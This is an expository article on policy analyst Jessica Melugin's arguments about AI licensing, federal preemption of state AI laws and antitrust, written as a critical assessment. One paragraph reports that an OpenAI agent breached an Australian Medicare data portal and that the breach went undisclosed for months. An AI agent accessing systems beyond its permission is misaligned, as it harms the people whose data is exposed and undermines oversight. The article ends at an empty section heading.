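# Jessica Melugin on AI policy at the Competitive Enterprise Institute

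## Who Jessica Melugin is and what she has published on AI

Jessica Melugin is an American policy analyst who directed the Center for Technology and Innovation at the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market policy group in Washington. Between 2023 and 2026 she commented on artificial intelligence in press statements, newspaper articles, radio interviews and testimony to Congress. Her position hardly changed. She held that AI has large potential benefits, that American companies lead the field, and that government overreach is the biggest threat to their lead.

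She made most of her comments in response to events in Washington. In 2023, the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Senate Judiciary Committee held a series of hearings on AI. President Biden issued an executive order on AI risks later that year, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 favored deregulation, but states including Colorado and California were writing their own rules. A proposal in Congress to suspend state AI regulation failed. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an order against those state laws (Arroyo, *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). He signed another on June 2, 2026, which set up what Lennett, in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), described as a framework for "voluntary" federal oversight.

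Fred L. Smith Jr. founded the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) in 1984. It works on regulation in fields including energy, finance, transport and health, and critics have questioned who funds it. CEI does advocacy as well as research, and says its technology work includes coalition activity, contacts with journalists and outreach on Capitol Hill alongside op-eds and studies. Melugin's AI work is mostly advocacy. It consists of short pieces written quickly for particular occasions, and readers can expect assertions that a longer study would have to support.

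Jessica Melugin came to AI with views she had already formed in other disputes over technology. Her work began with antitrust. She took a degree in government and art history at Claremont McKenna College, where her honors thesis traced the development of American antitrust law as it bore on the Microsoft trial. At the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), she wrote about online privacy, telecommunications, social media content and net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's biography, *Jessica Melugin*, lists those subjects and internet taxation, but not AI. The three studies CEI displays on her staff page concern corporate acquisitions, the regulation of social media as a common carrier, and a Federal Trade Commission report on the firms that manage prescription drug benefits.

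She was also an Antitrust and Competition Policy Fellow of the Innovators Network Foundation. Informa Connect's conference speaker profile, *Jessica Melugin*, dates the fellowship to 2022 and 2023, but she still gave the title when she testified to Congress in January 2026.

Melugin was director of the center until at least June 2, 2026, when the Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI) quoted her under that title. By November 2026, CEI had changed her biography to the past tense, writing that she "was the director" of the center.

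### Terms she uses

In the AI debate, licensing means requiring developers to get the government's permission before building or releasing a system. At a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, discussed how an agency might issue licenses for AI programs. The law firm Pillsbury reported that senators from both parties supported a new federal agency to monitor and license the technology. Licensing is stricter than a requirement to publish safety plans or report accidents, which lets a company release its model even if officials object.

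In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI Expert Warns One-Size-Fits-All Regulation of Artificial Intelligence will Hamper Innovation*, Melugin remarked that industry leaders often ask for regulation that keeps newer competitors out. Economists call this rent-seeking, which means gaining income through government favor, such as rules that burden rivals, instead of through better products. Suppose a license costs $5 million in tests and lawyers' fees. A company with $10 billion in revenue can easily pay that, but a startup with $3 million in the bank cannot, so the license protects the large company even though it has improved nothing.

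Ex ante regulation sets rules before any harm has occurred. The alternative is to enforce general laws on fraud, injury or monopoly after a company breaks them. Licensing is an ex ante rule, and so is the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which imposes duties in advance on certain large platforms that officials designate as "gatekeepers". Merger control is mixed, because an authority applies an old law but has to forecast what a company will do after the purchase.

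Melugin distrusts such forecasts, and she explained why most fully in a hearing that was not about AI. In *Written Statement of Jessica Melugin*, Melugin (2026) told a House subcommittee about the video rental chain Blockbuster, which dropped its bid for a rival, Hollywood Entertainment, in 2005 under pressure from antitrust officials. The officials were worried about the combined power of two chains of shops, but the market was already moving away from shops, and Netflix had three million subscribers for DVDs by mail. She uses the case to argue that regulators cannot predict what will come next, but a single case does not show how often they get it wrong or whether consumers lost anything when the two chains stayed apart.

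The same statement is a fair guide to the consumer welfare standard, the view that antitrust should judge conduct by its effect on consumers, through price, output, quality and innovation. People who reject the standard think that a corporation's large size can be harmful in itself, for instance to small businesses or to politics. Melugin explained the analysis to the subcommittee using streaming mergers as an example. An authority must first decide which products compete, which lawyers call defining the relevant market. She asked whether that market contains only subscription video, or also cable, broadcast television and YouTube. The answer matters because a service with a third of all video subscriptions might account for a tenth of all viewing. The next step is to measure market shares, which she thought was hard when households keep several subscriptions at once and phone companies bundle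 them with other services. After that, a court weighs the likely harm to consumers against the likely gains. She listed a larger selection, lower costs and better recommendations as possible gains from the proposed merger of Netflix and Warner Bros. Discovery.

Preemption means federal law overriding state law on the same subject. Congress can preempt state rules permanently or for a limited time, with or without putting federal rules in their place. In the AI debate, a moratorium is temporary preemption, a fixed period in which states may not enforce AI laws, as some members of Congress proposed in 2025. Supporters of preemption usually call the current situation a "patchwork", meaning that many differing state laws are in force at once.

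### Her AI output, 2023 to 2026

The following items contain her own words and nobody else's, although in the radio items the station summarized much of what she said.

- Press statement, probably May 16, 2023: a Competitive Enterprise Institute release on a Senate Judiciary Committee hearing with technology executives.
- Testimony, April 2, 2025: Melugin, in *Jessica Melugin Testimony before House Judiciary Subcommittee*, on competition in the AI industry.
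- Written answers, April 17, 2025: replies to Representative J. Luis Correa after the same hearing, entered in the House Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
- Op-ed, July 28, 2025: Melugin (2025), in *Current Antitrust Actions Endanger America's AI Edge*, for Civitas Outlook, on the government's cases against large technology companies.
- Radio interview, probably July 2025: Chicago's Morning Answer's *White House AI Strategy Garners Praise and Caution From Tech Policy Expert*, with the host Dan Proft, on the administration's AI plan.
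- Radio interview, December 2025: Chicago's Morning Answer's *Trump AI Order Sparks Debate Over Innovation, Federal Authority, and Parental Rights*, with Proft, on the order against state AI laws.
- Radio interview, undated: Chicago's Morning Answer's *Senator Hawley's AI Concerns Are Legitimate But His Government-First Conclusions Are Wrong*, with Proft, on Senator Josh Hawley's proposals.
- Conference panel, undated: "AI Through the Eyes of Antitrust", at an Informa Connect event.

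She shared the next group with co-authors, colleagues or other organizations, or CEI issued them as an institution.

- Regulatory comment, 2025 docket: CEI's reply to a request for information on AI and regulatory reform from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which the Competitive Enterprise Institute includes among her work.
- Coalition letter, January 28, 2026: Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), addressed to Congress, with Melugin signing for CEI.
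- Op-ed, about late May 2026: Nighohossian and Melugin, in *How AI is already improving lives*, written with Jeremy Nighohossian for Tribune News Service, on the benefits of AI.
- Press release, June 2, 2026: the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump EO on AI recognizes innovation imperative but leaves room for overreach*, with separate statements by Melugin and her colleague Wayne Crews.

The date of the first press statement is an inference, because CEI did not date the release and the Senate Judiciary Committee held several AI hearings that year. *The Future is Here* (2023), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts the July 25 hearing as the fifth. But Melugin was responding to executives who had discussed federal licensing, which fits the hearing with Altman, held on May 16 according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023).

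Some of her other work is related to AI but not about it. The Washington Examiner applied its AI tag to her April 2025 article on the FTC's case against Meta and her July piece in *Washington Examiner* magazine on online rules for minors. Of her recent blog posts, the one closest to AI criticizes the European Commission for moving to designate Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services as gatekeepers. Cloud computing is very important to AI companies, but the post is about European competition policy.

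How far a reader can fairly hold Melugin to a statement depends on whether the words are her own or shared. In the June 2026 release, Crews set out a theory that the greatest danger of AI is "misalignment by design", his phrase for a growing fusion of government priorities with private innovation. Melugin contributed two sentences, which were much milder. She approved of the order for stopping short of mandatory licensing, warned that it left room for later overreach, and asked Congress to balance safety against innovation and American competitiveness.

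She was similarly measured on the radio about Hawley, a Missouri Republican who wants binding legal duties for technology companies on power supply, household electricity rates and water. Hawley had also said that ChatGPT coached a sixteen-year-old with suicidal thoughts in making a noose. Chicago's Morning Answer reported that Melugin called his concerns real and his questions legitimate but disagreed with him about the remedy.

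Melugin's op-ed with Nighohossian explains most fully why she thinks there is so much to lose. They complained that public debate neglects the good that AI does, especially in medicine. Their main example was AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the structure of proteins and for which two of the company's employees shared half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in chemistry. In the version published in Gulf Today, *How AI is already improving lives* (2026), they explained that researchers used to spend months making new proteins in a laboratory and finding out by trial and error what they did, and that AlphaFold has greatly shortened this process. They concluded that there will be more medicines at lower cost. The first part of the argument is sound, since AlphaFold did change structural biology, but the conclusion is too hasty. A predicted structure helps a chemist choose what to test,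 but a drug must still pass clinical trials in people, which take up much of the time and money in drug development.

### The coalition letter of January 2026

Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, headed the list of 43 signatories, which included free-market policy groups and trade associations such as NetChoice and the Consumer Technology Association. The Competitive Enterprise Institute lists the letter under Melugin's name in its *Coalition Letters*, so it evidently treated the letter as her project within the institute. She endorsed the letter, but nothing indicates that she drafted it.

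The signatories asked Congress to preempt "certain" state AI laws for a limited period while it developed a national framework. They argued that a few large states could set rules for the whole country, that differing rules raise costs which companies pass on to consumers, and that small firms suffer most because they cannot absorb those costs. They said they did not want to leave AI unregulated, and that existing laws and federal agencies would continue to apply. They did not say which state laws to preempt, how long the pause should last, or what the framework should contain, all details a legislator would need to specify. Leaving these open probably helped to collect signatures, because groups that want a federal AI statute and groups that would be happy without one could both sign.

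A second letter followed on March 24, 2026, after the White House had published a legislative framework for AI. Its 32 signatories urged Congress to adopt the president's plan and praised him at greater length than the January group had (Independent Women, 2026). Many of the same organizations signed, but neither CEI nor Melugin did. Their absence is weak evidence of disagreement, since groups skip letters for many reasons.

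In these documents, Melugin opposes federal licensing and broad federal rules for AI, state AI laws, and antitrust action against the companies that build it. Her positions are in some tension, because she wants Washington to hold back on licensing and antitrust, on the grounds that officials cannot foresee where the technology is going, but wants Congress to act soon on state laws.

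## The case against licensing and broad federal AI rules

Melugin first argued against licensing in a Competitive Enterprise Institute press statement, almost certainly on May 16, 2023, the day Sam Altman and others discussed AI oversight with the Senate Judiciary Committee. She wrote that the members of Congress at the hearing had "absolutely no idea" how the technology worked. She accepted that AI would cause problems, some obvious, such as disputes over privacy and intellectual property, and others that nobody could predict. But she thought federal licensing was the wrong response, because officials cannot anticipate the problems, technology changes faster than rules do, and companies fix what goes wrong "better and faster" than regulators. She also expected established companies to use the rules against newer rivals, and politicians to use them for their own purposes. She appealed to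 "regulatory history" but gave no example.

### Foresight and speed

Her claim about foresight is strongest against detailed technical rules. A standard that Congress wrote for the chatbots of 2023 would poorly suit the agents that now carry out long tasks on their own. But a license does not have to depend on a forecast. An agency could test a finished model, for instance on whether it helps people break into computer networks, and decide based on the results. The government would need technical staff to do this, but it can hire them. And if nobody can foresee the problems, neither can the companies, so legislators cannot decide whether to act or wait on the basis of that ignorance alone.

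*ICLE Comments to OSTP on AI Regulatory Reform*, which the International Center for Law & Economics sent to the White House science office, makes a better argument for waiting. It recommends applying existing statutes while gathering evidence, because waiting has "option value". A government that waits can still regulate later, with better information, but one that adopts a bad rule may never recover the costs.

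Suppose a product has a one in five chance of doing $30 billion of damage a year, and a rule that would prevent it would cost companies $10 billion a year. The expected damage is $6 billion a year, less than the cost of the rule, so a legislator should wait, and can still pass the rule if the damage appears. Now suppose the damage would be $500 billion, all at once and irreversible. The expected loss is $100 billion, and a rule that Congress passes afterwards prevents none of it. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* calls this side of the problem an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too slowly leaves societies vulnerable. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how large and how reversible the harms are. Most of the harms Melugin discussed, such as fraud and lost jobs, are ones a government can address after they appear.

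A recent incident bears on Melugin's claim that companies respond faster. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay was in disclosure, and a company can repair a fault quickly while telling nobody. But customers and courts can only punish a company for faults they know about, so the market response that Melugin relies on also needs disclosure. The incident reflects poorly on government too, since Australian officials apparently did not find the breach themselves. One incident cannot show who is faster in general, but it does support a duty to report accidents promptly, which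 is a much lighter rule than a license.

### Existing law first

Melugin's answers to a House subcommittee on April 2, 2025, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee transcript, amount to an alternative: apply existing laws case by case and let Congress consider new ones when a problem arises. She said that fraud is still illegal whatever technology is involved, and that price fixing by algorithm is still price fixing.

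She said she was not arguing against every legal response to AI. She called intellectual property "a bit of a moving target" and the worries of artists and journalists "very valid", and thought Congress might have to adjust the law, though perhaps not yet. She would not guess how the courts would rule on training with copyrighted material. She thought limits on data could hurt the next companies to enter the field, but added that more data is not always better and that developers were finding substitutes, such as computer-generated synthetic data. She also did not rule out new privacy legislation.

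She also agreed that some people would lose their jobs to automation. She called this "tragic" for the individual and hoped that the gain to the economy would compensate "in some way". She did not say how, and workers who lose their jobs do not share in that gain unless somebody passes it on to them.

Another witness, Alvaro Bedoya, gave examples that both help and hurt her proposal. Bedoya was a Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) whom President Trump had just tried to remove. He said that in 2023 the FTC alleged that Amazon's voice assistant Alexa kept recordings of children by default, and kept transcripts even after parents asked for deletion. One reason Amazon gave was that it needed to train its algorithms. The FTC could bring that case under existing law, as Melugin would want.

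But Bedoya also described film sets where crews scanned background actors from head to toe without explanation or pay, and call centers that appeared to record their best workers to build software that would replace them. He wanted a workplace privacy law. Under Melugin's own rule, this could be the time for Congress to act, but she did not say how serious the harm must be or who decides that the old laws have failed.

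Her case-by-case approach to AI also requires enforcement agencies that have someone available to decide the cases. Bedoya told the subcommittee that the FTC had frozen a case about insulin prices, unrelated to AI, for at least 105 days because the administration considered him and a colleague dismissed and the two remaining commissioners had recused themselves.

Case-by-case enforcement also hurts companies, because they may learn what the law allows only when somebody sues. CEI made this complaint about antitrust in *CEI comments on Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence*, which Melugin signed with Alex Reinauer, a research fellow. They told the White House science office that antitrust law is often ambiguous and that industry needs clear guidance before it can invest with confidence. They wanted the FTC to prepare new guidelines on collaboration between competitors, including work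 on AI safety and security, after public hearings and a 90-day comment period. The request is sensible but hard to reconcile with the advice to wait and see, because if companies need to know in advance which joint projects are legal, they could use the same clarity about liability for what their models do.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute's (2025) comments, dated October 27, represent the views of the institute and expressly not those of any employee or donor, so they are a weaker guide to Melugin's own position than her testimony. Their largest figure, a $2.155 trillion cost of federal regulation in 2025, comes from CEI's own annual survey and covers the whole economy, so it can't show what AI rules cost. EPIC, a privacy group, took the opposite side in the same docket. In *Comments from the Electronic Privacy Information Center*, it urged the office to withdraw its request and work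 out which regulations would make AI serve the public.

### Her verdicts on presidents' orders and plans

Melugin called President Biden's order of October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, *Executive Order 14110*, 2023) "a perfect example of the rush to regulate". She told the subcommittee that she would have opposed it even if she had agreed with its rules, because neither Congress nor the courts had worked them out. This objection is fair, since a president can impose an order without a vote and the next president can cancel it, as Trump did. Her other complaint, that the order put "large restrictions" on innovation, is harder to defend. According to The Washington Times (2023), the order required technology companies to share AI test results with the government, which is a far lighter duty than getting a license.

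Melugin called Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 "a mixed bag". In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *CEI experts react to White House AI Action Plan*, she praised its resistance to state rules, its review of FTC actions and its efforts to cut red tape. She also thought the administration had "too much faith in what can be predicted and funded efficiently", and that parts of the plan could create more of the red tape it was supposed to remove.

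The plan also aimed to remove "woke" bias from AI, and Melugin asked who would tell bias apart from minority opinion or skepticism. She went further on Chicago's Morning Answer, where she objected on free speech grounds to the government certifying AI as unbiased and said, "Let users decide what they trust". She doubted officials' judgment under a Republican president as she had under a Democratic one, though she called the overall plan a "course correction".

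Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 came closest to her main concern. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that the administration had briefly considered licensing the most powerful models. According to the Hoover Institution, Trump withdrew a more ambitious order in May because it "could've been a blocker" to American AI. The order he signed lets companies voluntarily give the government access to frontier models for thirty days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*.

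In her short comment in the Competitive Enterprise Institute release on that order, Melugin saw "plenty of room for future regulatory overreach" but did not name the provision that worried her. It may have been the thirty-day window, because a later administration could try to make it compulsory. Ferren and Nguyen, in *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, also read the order as a shift toward federal oversight.

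Public opinion gives her less support than she assumed. She told the House subcommittee that she did not think most Americans wanted AI to be "really, really regulated". CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership* cites a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 percent wanted it to put speed first. People who favor safety rules may still dislike licensing, but respondents were weighing the same trade-off she had in mind.

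### The benefits of AI and the cost of delay

The May 2026 op-ed by Jeremy Nighohossian and Melugin, which the Miami Herald also carried, rests on the idea that people miss out on a useful technology's benefits while regulation delays it. They wrote that the leading models double their capabilities every four months. Besides AlphaFold, they cited a Mayo Clinic system that can detect cancer up to three years earlier than current systems. They also cited radiologists, whom experts ten years ago expected AI to replace. There are now more radiologists than before, and AI helps them with documentation and reports. Other examples were transcription for deaf people, image descriptions for blind people, and AI agents that could build a website for a business too small to hire someone. The two writers expected AI to provide tutors for children worldwide and greatly lower language barriers. They asked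 lawmakers not to block AI's growth out of fear.

Nighohossian and Melugin did not estimate how long a licensing system would delay products or how much harm the delay would do. Their medical examples also come from a field where prior approval is normal. The US Food and Drug Administration already reviews many AI tools for reading scans before companies may sell them. That review may well have slowed some good products, but it did not stop radiologists from adopting AI. A license for frontier models might have little effect on these specialized tools, but it could have a large one if companies build them on frontier models. The effect would therefore depend on which models the license covered.

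They were also more confident about the future than Melugin's argument from ignorance allows. They wrote that the effects of broad new technologies are "notoriously difficult to anticipate", noting that few people foresaw the app economy the iPhone would create. Yet they were sure that AI would follow electricity and the automobile, which they said had improved "the lives of everyone". If the effects are so hard to predict, both the benefits and the harms are uncertain. "Everyone" is also a stronger word than Melugin used in 2025, when she admitted that some workers would lose out. And if capabilities really double every four months, rules will go out of date quickly, but a government that waits a year for evidence will face models eight times as capable.

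### Who gains from regulation

At the 2025 hearing, Representative Hank Johnson, a Georgia Democrat, reminded the witnesses that technology executives had spent two years asking Washington to regulate them. Now, he said, "three lobbyists" had come to ask for no regulation at all. He asked Melugin what had changed. She replied that she was not a lobbyist, since lobbyists have to register. Johnson answered that her funding came from the industry she was representing and moved on to another subject, so she never answered his question. Her 2023 statement that industry leaders often ask for rules that hold back competitors could explain why the executives had asked for regulation, but it would not explain why they would stop.

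Johnson was partly right about the money. CEI says in *Donate to CEI* that it takes no government grants and relies on individuals, foundations and corporations. Google's *Trade Associations and Membership Organizations* lists CEI among the groups that received the most substantial contributions from the company's US policy team, without giving amounts. The same list includes the Abundance Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, which employ the other two witnesses whom Johnson called lobbyists. Meta names all three groups among those it worked with in 2025, but this does not establish that it paid them. Google also supports the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for American Progress, so its money does not prove that a group shares its views.

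Most of the traceable money comes from elsewhere. Grantable's *Competitive Enterprise Institute*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $24.2 million in grants to CEI between 2021 and 2024. More than half came through DonorsTrust and Vanguard Charitable, which distribute money for donors they need not name. The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, gave $15,000 in 2024. The filings cover only grants from foundations and other nonprofits, so they would not include a direct gift from Google. The technology industry's full share is therefore unknown. In an older news story on Consumer Watchdog's website, CEI said it was "not unusual" to receive support from companies that did not agree with it on everything.

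Melugin argues that licenses protect large companies. If she is right, Google would profit from them, and an analyst who wanted to please Google would have a reason to support licensing, which Melugin opposes. The suspicion that donors influence her positions is therefore weaker on licensing than on antitrust, where she opposes cases against CEI's corporate donors.

Industry leaders were asking for rules again by the fall of 2026. *Big Tech is leading AI safety guardrail calls* (Hallas, 2026) reported critics' fears that the campaign would push aside American companies that favor open-source models. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading laboratories and let the government block risky training. Developers would also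 wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which means that an industry has gained control of the rules that are supposed to restrain it.

Melugin's 2023 statement was about licensing in general, but her reasoning can be applied to each of Amodei's proposals. Testing and risk assessments have fixed costs, which burden small developers more heavily, as she would predict. The waiting period would have the opposite effect, since it would mainly slow the leading companies, including Anthropic, and give others time to catch up. The power to block training is the proposal closest to a license, although a developer could go ahead unless officials objected.

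A rule that benefits Anthropic could still be a good one, because it could also prevent accidents. Some people who want more than voluntary safeguards have no leading AI company to protect. Turing Award-winning computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, for example, argue that companies cannot be left to regulate themselves, because commercial pressure favors speed over caution.

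## The case for overriding state AI laws

Melugin wants Congress to hold back on most AI questions but to act on state laws. According to the transcript, she told a House Judiciary subcommittee in April 2025 that "the biggest thing Congress could do" was to consider preempting them. The next month, the House Energy and Commerce Committee put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill. She welcomed it in CEI's *A light in the darkness*, a three-paragraph post that begins with "the joy of federal preemption".

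Melugin argues that AI is interstate commerce and therefore a matter for Congress. She says fifty different sets of rules would raise costs, and that companies would end up following the rules of the strictest large state, so California or New York would in effect regulate everyone. She also argues that the burden would help China, whose companies would not face it.

### Interstate commerce

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. A company may train a model in one state, run it in data centers in several others and sell it in all fifty. In her post, Melugin called it "absurd on principle" to doubt that this is interstate commerce and therefore a matter for federal rather than state authorities.

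The first half of that claim is sound, and LawAI, a legal research group, agrees that Congress can preempt at least some state AI laws. But the second half does not follow, because most goods cross state lines and states regulate them unless Congress stops them. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the pork sold there comes from other states. The commerce argument therefore shows that Congress has the power to preempt state AI laws, but the case for using that power depends on the other steps.

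Congress's power also has a limit, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) cited against the moratorium. The Supreme Court has held that Congress cannot simply forbid states to legislate in a field, but must also create a federal scheme that regulates the private companies or people involved. Supporters of preemption can point to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating fares and routes while the federal government gave up its own control over them. Congress can therefore preempt state laws in order to deregulate, but it has to write the statute as a rule about companies. A bare ban on state AI laws might not have survived in court.

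### Costs, large states and China

In her post, Melugin put the number of state AI bills "enacted or pending" at about 1,000 and called the result a "regulatory hellscape". Companies don't have to comply with pending bills, and most never become law. The Next Web's *Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that legislators introduced 1,208 AI bills in 2025 and that 145, or 12 percent, became law. Those 145 laws are still a lot for a small company to read, but they are only about a seventh of her figure.

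Melugin's opponents disagree about whether differing state rules are a burden. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump's Executive Order on AI Creates a Dangerous Regulatory Vacuum* concedes that a 50-state patchwork makes compliance harder for companies that operate nationally. Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argues that the complaint "rings hollow", because makers of cars, toys, food and drugs have all coped with local rules. But this comparison partly helps Melugin. Car and drug makers cope partly because Washington sets the main safety standards for their products, and states cannot set a different car safety standard where a federal one exists. That is a good argument for a federal AI standard, but not for a moratorium on state laws without one.

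In a December 2025 radio interview, Melugin said that companies facing dozens of conflicting rules would default to the most restrictive ones, according to a summary by Chicago's Morning Answer. Reason quotes a similar prediction from Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, who thinks any comprehensive California AI law will probably become "the de facto national standard" because the state's market is so big and so many AI companies are based there.

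This is plausible, but it weakens the previous step. If every company follows California's rule everywhere, each has one rule to follow instead of fifty, and most of the cost of complying with different state rules disappears. The remaining complaint is that it is undemocratic for Texans to live under rules that Californians voted for. That is a serious objection, but it would apply even if California's rule cost very little.

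Melugin told the House subcommittee that regulatory hurdles and legal worries divert firms' limited energy from making the best product, and that much of the world would then use Chinese products. In CEI's *AI Executive Order preempts state regulation, promotes US competitiveness*, she said fifty regimes would put American firms at an "unfair advantage globally", evidently meaning a disadvantage. Thierer makes the argument more fully in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, saying that AI systems become more useful as more people use them, so state rules that divide the market can do harm beyond lawyers' fees.

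Neither of them shows that the burden is large enough to change who leads. A state law also generally applies to anyone who sells in the state, including a Chinese company, though collecting a fine from one may be difficult. China also has its own AI rules, a point Representative Jerrold Nadler, a New York Democrat, made at the April hearing by entering a tracker of Chinese AI regulation into the record. Whether state laws help China depends on how much they cost the leading AI companies, which three recent laws make it possible to check.

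### One developer under three state laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all regulate companies that train the most capable models. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes them as closely related. Although they differ in some details, all three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

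| Law | Deadline for reporting a serious incident | Independent audit | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | None | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | None | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Every year from 2028 | $3 million for a repeat violation |

Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue learns at nine on Monday, March 1, 2027 that thieves copied its model and used it in an attack that injured people. New York and Illinois require a report by nine on Thursday. California requires one by March 16, or within 24 hours if there is still an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If there is no such risk, the developer can meet all three deadlines by reporting to each state by nine on Thursday. From 2028, Illinois also requires the developer to hire an auditor, which the other two states allow.

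These laws overlap, but a developer can obey one without breaking another. The developer must send three reports to three sets of officials and make some extra filings about who owns the company. The laws would conflict if, for instance, one state required developers to correct a model for bias between groups and another forbade it. Melugin is right, though, that the strictest state in effect sets the rule for the others. A company that wants a single procedure will adopt the 72-hour deadline everywhere, although Congress never voted for it.

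If each state's paperwork costs the developer $1 million a year and the Illinois audit costs another $5 million, the total is $8 million, or 0.4 percent of its revenue. That would hardly slow it against a Chinese rival. If all fifty states passed such laws, each with its own audit, the bill would be $300 million, or 15 percent. Her argument works much better as a warning about where state legislation could lead than as a description of the present. California's law is the only one of the three in force at the end of 2026. New York's takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the Illinois law takes effect at about the same time.

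Melugin's claim that regulation often hurts small firms disproportionately also applies poorly to the frontier laws. She told the subcommittee that Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had hurt "the little guy disproportionately" and that many regulatory moves in the United States would do the same. The coalition letter she signed contains a similar complaint about differing state AI laws. But the GDPR applies to companies of almost any size, while the heaviest duties in the frontier laws fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Those duties normally don't apply to a startup that builds a product on someone else's model.

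A smaller company that trains its own frontier model does have some duties in California, including incident reports, but for now such a company cannot be very small. An Nvidia H100 chip performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or about $140 million at $2 an hour. The threshold will cover more companies as newer chips bring that price down.

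Other state laws, such as those on chatbots or the use of AI in hiring, do apply to small businesses. Melugin's point about small firms is stronger for these laws, but the recent bills in Congress would leave most of them in place.

### What she would leave to the states

Melugin has not been consistent about how much state AI law to override. LawAI said the moratorium she welcomed in 2025 would have "virtually eliminated targeted state AI regulation". In her statement on Trump's order that December, she asked for preemption of "most" state AI regulation. In a statement about child safety, probably from the same month, she asked for preemption of "some". The coalition letter she signed in January 2026 referred to "certain" laws, which she never listed.

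Her radio interview gives the best indication of where she would draw the line. She said the December order left states their traditional authority over consumer protection, fraud, privacy and criminal misuse of AI, and was aimed at the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that other companies build products on. This division is sensible because a company trains a model once for the whole country, while a fraud has a victim in a particular state.

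Melugin would leave privacy to the states, which is a bigger concession than it looks. In Reason, Neil Chilson, who testified alongside her in April 2025, gave California's privacy agency as a prime example of a state imposing its will on the country. He said the agency's rules on automated decisions force nationwide companies to re-engineer their products. Melugin would therefore have to accept the rules that worry Chilson or explain which privacy laws count as AI laws.

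Development and use are also hard to separate. The Future of Privacy Forum gives the example of a chatbot law. The law concerns use if it governs how a company offers a chatbot to the public, but a court might decide that it regulates development if it requires changes to how the company trains or tests the model before release.

### From the moratorium to the December order

The sponsors of the 2025 moratorium renamed it a "temporary pause", exempted generally applicable laws, cut it from ten years to five and applied it only to states that accepted new federal broadband money. The Senate still voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025 to remove it. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls the vote "a clear rejection" of a decade-long ban.

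The margin exaggerates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had pushed the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had lost. The Center for American Progress (2025), which opposed the moratorium, blames its defeat partly on bad drafting and the awkward changes needed to fit it into a budget bill. The vote is strong evidence against that proposal but weaker evidence against preemption in general.

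Republicans tried again in November 2025. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that they were circulating new language they hoped to attach to the annual defense bill. Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation [WLF], 2026). The defense bill attempt also failed, and Trump signed the order on December 11.

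The order told the attorney general to set up a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some broadband money for states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order does not preempt state laws, although the headline on CEI's release said that it "preempts state regulation". A president can direct federal officials and announce a policy, but generally cannot cancel a state law by decree. Ropes & Gray warned in *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) that the administration's legal theories "may face significant obstacles in court".

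Melugin's position was more cautious than the headline. She asked Congress to "codify this approach" and said on the radio that lasting preemption would probably need legislation. She largely agrees that the order is legally weak, so that objection does not undermine her position.

An order can still have effects without a court victory. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act. In May 2026, before any court ruled, the state replaced the act with a law that mainly requires giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version drops important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have sped up the change, but Colorado's politicians had their own doubts about the act. The order did not stop much regulation elsewhere. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that six months after the order, states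 were increasingly regulating AI, although with narrower bills than before.

### The Kids Online Safety Act

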